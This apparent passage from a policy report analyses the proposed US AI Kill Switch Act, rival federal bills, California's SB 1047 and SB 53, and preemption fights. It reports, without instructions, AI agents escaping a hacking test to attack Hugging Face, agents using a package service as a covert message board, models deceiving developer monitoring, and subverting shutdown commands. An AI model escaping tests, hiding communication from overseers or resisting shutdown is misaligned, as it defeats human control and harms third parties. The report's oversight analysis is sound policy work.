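Several AI company leaders have called for more government involvement in AI, but those calls were not endorsements of the bill. In June, before the bill was public, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. He was talking about the ability to slow AI development, whereas the bill deals with stopping particular models.

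Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could be "capable of taking over the entire internet". Lieu describes a similar danger, but Amodei's remedy is different. Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and wanted the US government to help with international coordination. Both men support putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, also publicly agreed with Amodei.

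On 14 September, Microsoft published a voluntary code of conduct for keeping humans in control of AI. The company can change the code whenever it likes, and DHS could not enforce it. Bill Gates has criticized the kill-switch debate, but he no longer runs Microsoft, so his criticism should not be taken as the company's view.

The companies may be keeping quiet because opposing an off switch would look bad so soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, while supporting the bill would mean inviting DHS to give them orders. Lieu has tried to win them over. In November he asked the industry whether it would rather have one set of federal rules or 50 sets of state ones, Broadband Breakfast reported.

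No major industry association or civil liberties organisation appears to have taken a position on the bill. The civil liberties groups' silence is surprising because they fought the "internet kill switch" bill in 2010 and went to court over the procedure for shutting down mobile networks. This bill raises the same worries about emergency powers and secrecy, although it would let the government stop a company's product rather than people's phone calls.

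### The White House and DHS

Trump made his clearest comment on a kill switch on 15 April, three months before the bill appeared. Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he answered "There should be" when Fox Business asked about government safeguards such as a kill switch. The full exchange is more ambiguous. According to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), Maria Bartiromo asked two questions together: whether the government should have some safeguards, and "Should there be a kill switch for some of these AI agents?" Trump answered and immediately turned to America's lead over China, without mentioning who should control the switch.

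The Future of Life Institute welcomed the remark the next day as support for an off switch. The administration was changing its mind about AI at the time. Officials had argued that any safety rules would hold back innovation, but WLRN (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed them enough to start talking about safety. The debate led to Trump's executive order of 2 June on voluntary testing, which did not include a power to shut models down.

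By September Trump sounded very different. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September he complained about "negative forces" predicting harms that he said would not happen. The next day he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and wrote that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country already had. ABC News adds that he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a podcast interview that day, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed about AI.

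Trump wrote the September posts in response to technology leaders who wanted more oversight, so they don't show what he thinks of H.R. 9917. Because he regards himself as the guardrail, he might like a law that let his own Homeland Security Secretary switch models off. He would have less reason to like the parts that limit this power, such as the list of triggers and court review.

Vice President JD Vance said in November, after a series of technology failures, that the administration did not expect a crisis but had to "be prepared for everything". He was not talking about the bill, and no White House adviser appears to have endorsed or opposed it.

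If the bill became law now, Secretary of Homeland Security Markwayne Mullin would issue the orders. He testified on 18 November before the House Homeland Security Committee, which has had the bill since July. Neither he nor his department appears to have said publicly whether they want the power.

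## Rival bills and the prospects of passage

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has not left the House Homeland Security Committee, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The bill would let the government stop an AI model after something goes wrong, while most rival proposals would have it check models beforehand.

### The bill's progress since July

The committee does not appear to have held a hearing on the bill or a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full House. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill together. The FRONTIER Act, a broader AI bill that reached the House the same day, had six sponsors, three from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

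Lieu promoted the bill again in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. However, House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said that AI companies "can self-regulate" (Mollenkamp and Behrmann, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). He also signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

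Democrats won both houses in November. On 9 November Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could still pass the bill "in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. On 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post in the House, by acclamation, Broadband Breakfast reported. From January he will help set the majority's agenda, which should help a new version of the bill get a vote in 2027. His promotion helps the current bill much less, because Johnson decides what the House votes on until January.

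### Senator Kennedy's attempt to pass an off-switch bill

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act seems to be the only off-switch bill to reach the floor of either house this year. On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote as long as no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. The Senate took no vote on Kennedy's bill and has never considered Lieu's, H.R. 9917. Headlines such as The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) can give the mistaken impression that a majority voted the idea down or that the blocked bill was Lieu's.

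Kennedy said his bill would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the company would control. As he described it, the bill might not apply to a model that a company never sells, such as OpenAI's prototype.

Paul objected partly to the bill's breadth. He said an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". H.R. 9917 largely avoids this problem because prescription software would rarely meet its computing and revenue thresholds. DHS could lower those thresholds, however, so Paul's objection would still have some basis.

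Paul also objected to the procedure, telling reporters the next day that it would be "crazy" for the Senate to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the floor, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted Congress to hear from the industry first, and offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. Paul's objection was reasonable, since the bill had skipped the normal committee process, but it is also a reason for the House committee to hold a hearing on H.R. 9917, which has been waiting since July.

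Kennedy also told Fox News that he saw "no appetite in my caucus" for any AI legislation. If a Republican could not get a narrower bill past his own party, Lieu and Moran have little chance of passing theirs by unanimous consent.

### How the main proposals compare

The proposals differ most in when the government could act.

| Proposal | Main requirement or power | Who would be covered | When it would apply | Who would be in charge |
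|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | A working off switch, and government orders to use it | Companies above the computing and revenue thresholds | Orders only after a covered incident | DHS, with fines of up to $20 million a day |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | A working off switch | Companies selling advanced models in the US | When a company decides to use it | The company |
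| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Reports of safety incidents | AI developers | After an incident | The federal government would receive the reports |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Lawler and Gottheimer) | Standards for identifying, monitoring and cutting off AI agents | Builders, operators and users of agents | While agents are in use | The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards |
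| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Published safety frameworks, outside audits and incident reports | Large frontier developers | Throughout a model's development and use | The Commerce Department |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Government evaluation | Developers of advanced AI | Before a model's release | The Energy Department |
| Dario Amodei's outline | Risk assessments, outside testing and a power to block training | Frontier developers | Before training and between models | The federal government |

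Some of these bills would fill gaps in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, deals with how to identify whose agents are attacking. According to Giella, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to track agents, verify who built and operates them, monitor them in real time and revoke their access.

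Such a system could have helped Hugging Face identify OpenAI's agents in July, and it could help DHS work out which company should receive an order. But standards and guidelines are usually voluntary, and an agent that has escaped from a test or uses stolen passwords might carry no identification. A network owner could still block an agent without identification.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, from late June, overlaps with H.R. 9917 more directly. According to Nextgov, it would require developers to report safety incidents involving their models, and H.R. 9917 has its own reporting requirement. If Congress passed both without coordinating them, a company might have to report the same event twice under different definitions. Congress could also pass Moran's bill alone. This would avoid the controversy over shutdown orders and give officials better information about how often developers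 lose control of their models, but it would not give officials any new way to act on that information.

### Proposals that would act before an incident

The FRONTIER Act is the broadest of the House bills. Mollenkamp and Behrmann report that it would make large developers publish risk-management frameworks, including information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". The bill also covers outside audits and incident reports. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, favors putting the work in the Commerce Department, where she says the public can see it, rather than burying it in the national security apparatus. H.R. 9917 gives the work to DHS and exempts companies' reports from public-records laws.

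Audits might have caught some of OpenAI's problems before the intrusion, such as a package service that agents were using as a message board, but audits would do little during an attack. The FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9917 therefore complement each other fairly well, and Congress could combine them if it decided which department would receive incident reports.

In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced models. Their September 2025 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), is with the Senate Commerce Committee. According to PYMNTS, developers would have to give the department information about their systems and could not release a model until it met the testing programme's criteria. This power is much stronger than any in H.R. 9917, because the government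 could keep a model off the market even if no incident had occurred. It might have applied to Fable 5, whose weak point was a filter that researchers could get around, but would not clearly have applied to OpenAI's prototype, which caused its damage before any release.

Hawley told reporters in September that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". He presents the bill as a modest step, but a company that had to wait for permission to sell its main product would probably disagree.

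A group of senators was also negotiating a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill within about a week. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that by 29 September the negotiations had stalled and it was unclear whether senators could introduce anything before the election.

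Less ambitious measures ran into trouble too. Senators proposed having the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules on certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. On 1 October, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who promised to keep trying.

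The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, would go furthest. His office says it would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator was running. It would also ban systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. H.R. 9917 would allow a model with that ability, and DHS could act only after the model had used it. Sanders's bill has very little chance of becoming law soon, but it makes the AI Kill Switch Act look moderate, which may help Lieu win over undecided colleagues.

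### Dario Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed more regulation than Lieu and Moran have. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

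A power to stop training would address the period in which OpenAI lost track of its prototype, months before the public heard of it. But regulators would have to predict what a model might do, which is harder than establishing what one has done. A company could reasonably complain that officials had blocked a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars on a guess. H.R. 9917 avoids that complaint by requiring DHS to first find that an incident has occurred, but this means DHS could act too late.

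David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, dismissed the outline as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term refers to companies shaping rules to suit themselves, often to keep competitors out. The charge is weaker than it seems, because a rule that applied only to frontier developers would most burden Anthropic and two or three others, although Anthropic could withstand a waiting period better than a young rival could. Sacks's criticism still indicates that Amodei's support will not win over the White House.

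### California's earlier attempt

California's legislature passed an off-switch requirement two years before Lieu and Moran introduced theirs. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from training the largest models until they could carry out a "full shutdown". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Like H.R. 9917, SB 1047 used a threshold of $100 million of computing at cloud prices. It was also more precise on three points that the federal bill leaves open:

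- It fixed the price at the start of training, so a later fall in chip prices would not have changed which models it covered.
- It defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model, the model itself and any versions derived from it.
- It applied the shutdown duty only to copies that the developer controlled, which meant that a company could still release a model's weights.

Lieu and Moran could adopt all three with a few lines of text. They could also copy SB 1047's instruction that developers consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

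California's bill would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer that broke the law, and a court could have issued an injunction, but the bill did not let an official order a shutdown. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than the federal bill's 15 days.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting. The first criticism is fair and applies equally to H.R. 9917, at least until DHS changes the thresholds, but it supports adding rules for small models rather than dropping the off switch for large ones. The second applies less, because DHS would have to consider how companies deploy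 their systems when it updated the definitions.

In 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that does not require an off switch. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A frontier developer counts as large if its annual revenue is more than $500 million, so both dollar figures in H.R. 9917 have precedents in California.

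SB 53 also excludes minor incidents more narrowly. It counts a model's deception of its developer's monitoring as an incident only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. An agent that broke out of a hacking test to attack a stranger might well fall outside the exception for such evaluations, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and not deception. Congress could use similar wording to narrow H.R. 9917's exclusion for tests.

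### Whether federal rules should override state ones

Congress can generally override state laws on interstate business, a power called preemption. Federal rules can set a floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, or a ceiling, which does not. The dispute over which to choose has held up AI legislation as much as any disagreement over safety.

In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI rules. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas sought a last-minute compromise that would have protected some laws on child safety and on the imitation of artists' voices, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The compromise failed, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

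AI companies argue that 50 sets of state rules would be expensive to follow and could contradict each other. This argument is unusually strong for shutdown orders, because a model serves customers everywhere from the same data centres. If California ordered a developer to turn one off, users in Texas would probably lose it too. Opponents of a federal override of state laws reply that Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so an override could remove working state rules and put little in their place.

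Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups took the second view in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They asked for mandatory government standards, independent model testing and a federal floor. The signatories included the Alliance for Secure AI and the Future of Life Institute, which both endorsed H.R. 9917 in July, but the letter does not include a shutdown power among its minimum safeguards. These groups seem to regard the AI Kill Switch Act as useful but not the most urgent part of a federal law.

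The FRONTIER Act is now the main test of the issue in the House. It grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years. State attorneys general could still have sought penalties under that draft, but the federal government could have frozen a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Critics called the draft a "giveaway to the AI industry".

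The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On its face, that list does not include off switches, so California might still be able to pass a bill like SB 1047. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preserve more protective state laws and override weaker ones. She had not published the new text when Broadband Breakfast reported on the revised bill at the end of the month.

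Lieu said in December 2025 that federal law could override state law once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". In November 2026, however, he said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, and he is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states go further. The two statements are compatible if he thinks no current proposal is strong enough to justify an override.

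His position makes a large compromise harder. Many Republicans, and much of the industry, want an override in return for accepting federal rules, and a floor gives them very little of what they want. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also opposes an override if the federal standard is too weak. The AI Kill Switch Act has an advantage because it covers one narrow subject, so Congress could pass it without settling what happens to every state AI law.

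### The weeks that remain

Every bill that has not become law dies when a Congress ends. The current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, after which Lieu and Moran would have to reintroduce their bill under a new number and start again in committee.

The House would have to act quickly for the bill to pass in December. Johnson could skip the committee and schedule a vote under a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, but he has shown no interest in doing so. Members can force a vote by collecting 218 signatures on a petition, though the waiting periods would make that very difficult before January. In the Senate, the bill would need either unanimous consent or, in practice, 60 votes and several days of debate at the busiest time of the year.

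The most realistic route would be to attach the bill to one that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill or a spending bill. Neither sponsor appears to have announced a plan to do this. The president might hesitate to reject a defence bill because of one section, but Trump vetoed one in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for social media companies. Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

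Congress could not override a very late veto. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or return a bill. If Congress adjourns for good during that time, an unsigned bill dies, in what is called a pocket veto. In this Congress, any bill that reaches Trump after about 22 December could die this way, and the cutoff would be earlier if Congress adjourns sooner.

Lieu calls the bill common sense and thinks there is time to pass it. Kennedy said in September that a wider AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the lame-duck session as well, Everett and Gold reported. Senator Rick Scott of Florida listed Congress's other unfinished work, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The bill will very probably not pass this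 year, because bills with no hearing, no vote and no support from the Speaker rarely become law in four weeks.

### The next Congress

The bill's chances improve in January, especially in the House. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and schedule votes, and one of the bill's two authors will be among their leaders. Moran's support also lets them present it as bipartisan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Giella in November that voters had sent "an overwhelming message rejecting Big Tech". He hopes that Democrats will now pass both the AI Kill Switch Act and Moran's reporting bill. Steinhauser campaigns for these bills, so his reading of the election is optimistic, but the new majority has promised to act on AI.

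Democrats may still disagree about what to do first. Lieu has his own testing bill to finish, Trahan has the FRONTIER Act, and several committees could claim the subject. H.R. 9917 went to Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Science. Before the election, Lieu privately suggested that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI, Solender reported. Such a committee could help combine the bills, but select committees usually cannot send legislation to the floor unless the House gives them that power. Lieu and Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, led the House's AI task force together in the previous Congress.

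Passage will be harder in the Senate, where most bills will still need 60 votes and Democrats will therefore need Republican help. Hawley and Kennedy have both asked for action on dangerous AI, although Kennedy wants companies to keep control of the kill switch. Hawley is a plausible supporter because his bill would give the government more power over developers than Lieu's. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, another Republican who took the danger seriously in September, is retiring.

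President Trump could also veto the bill. Before the election he said that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. His public remarks on AI safeguards have been contradictory, so it is unclear what he would do with this bill. A version with Republican sponsors, or one included in a larger bill he wanted, would have a better chance than one that Democrats passed almost alone.

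Another serious incident could change the politics quickly. Warner told the Associated Press in September that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment", and the Hugging Face intrusion was apparently not enough of one. But Congress would probably give little scrutiny to a bill it passed in the days after a disaster, and the current text has faults. Starting again in January would at least give Lieu and Moran a chance to correct them. One possible change concerns open-weight models. Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect them, but his office reposted an account of the interview in which he left open adding them to the bill's "alert system" later.
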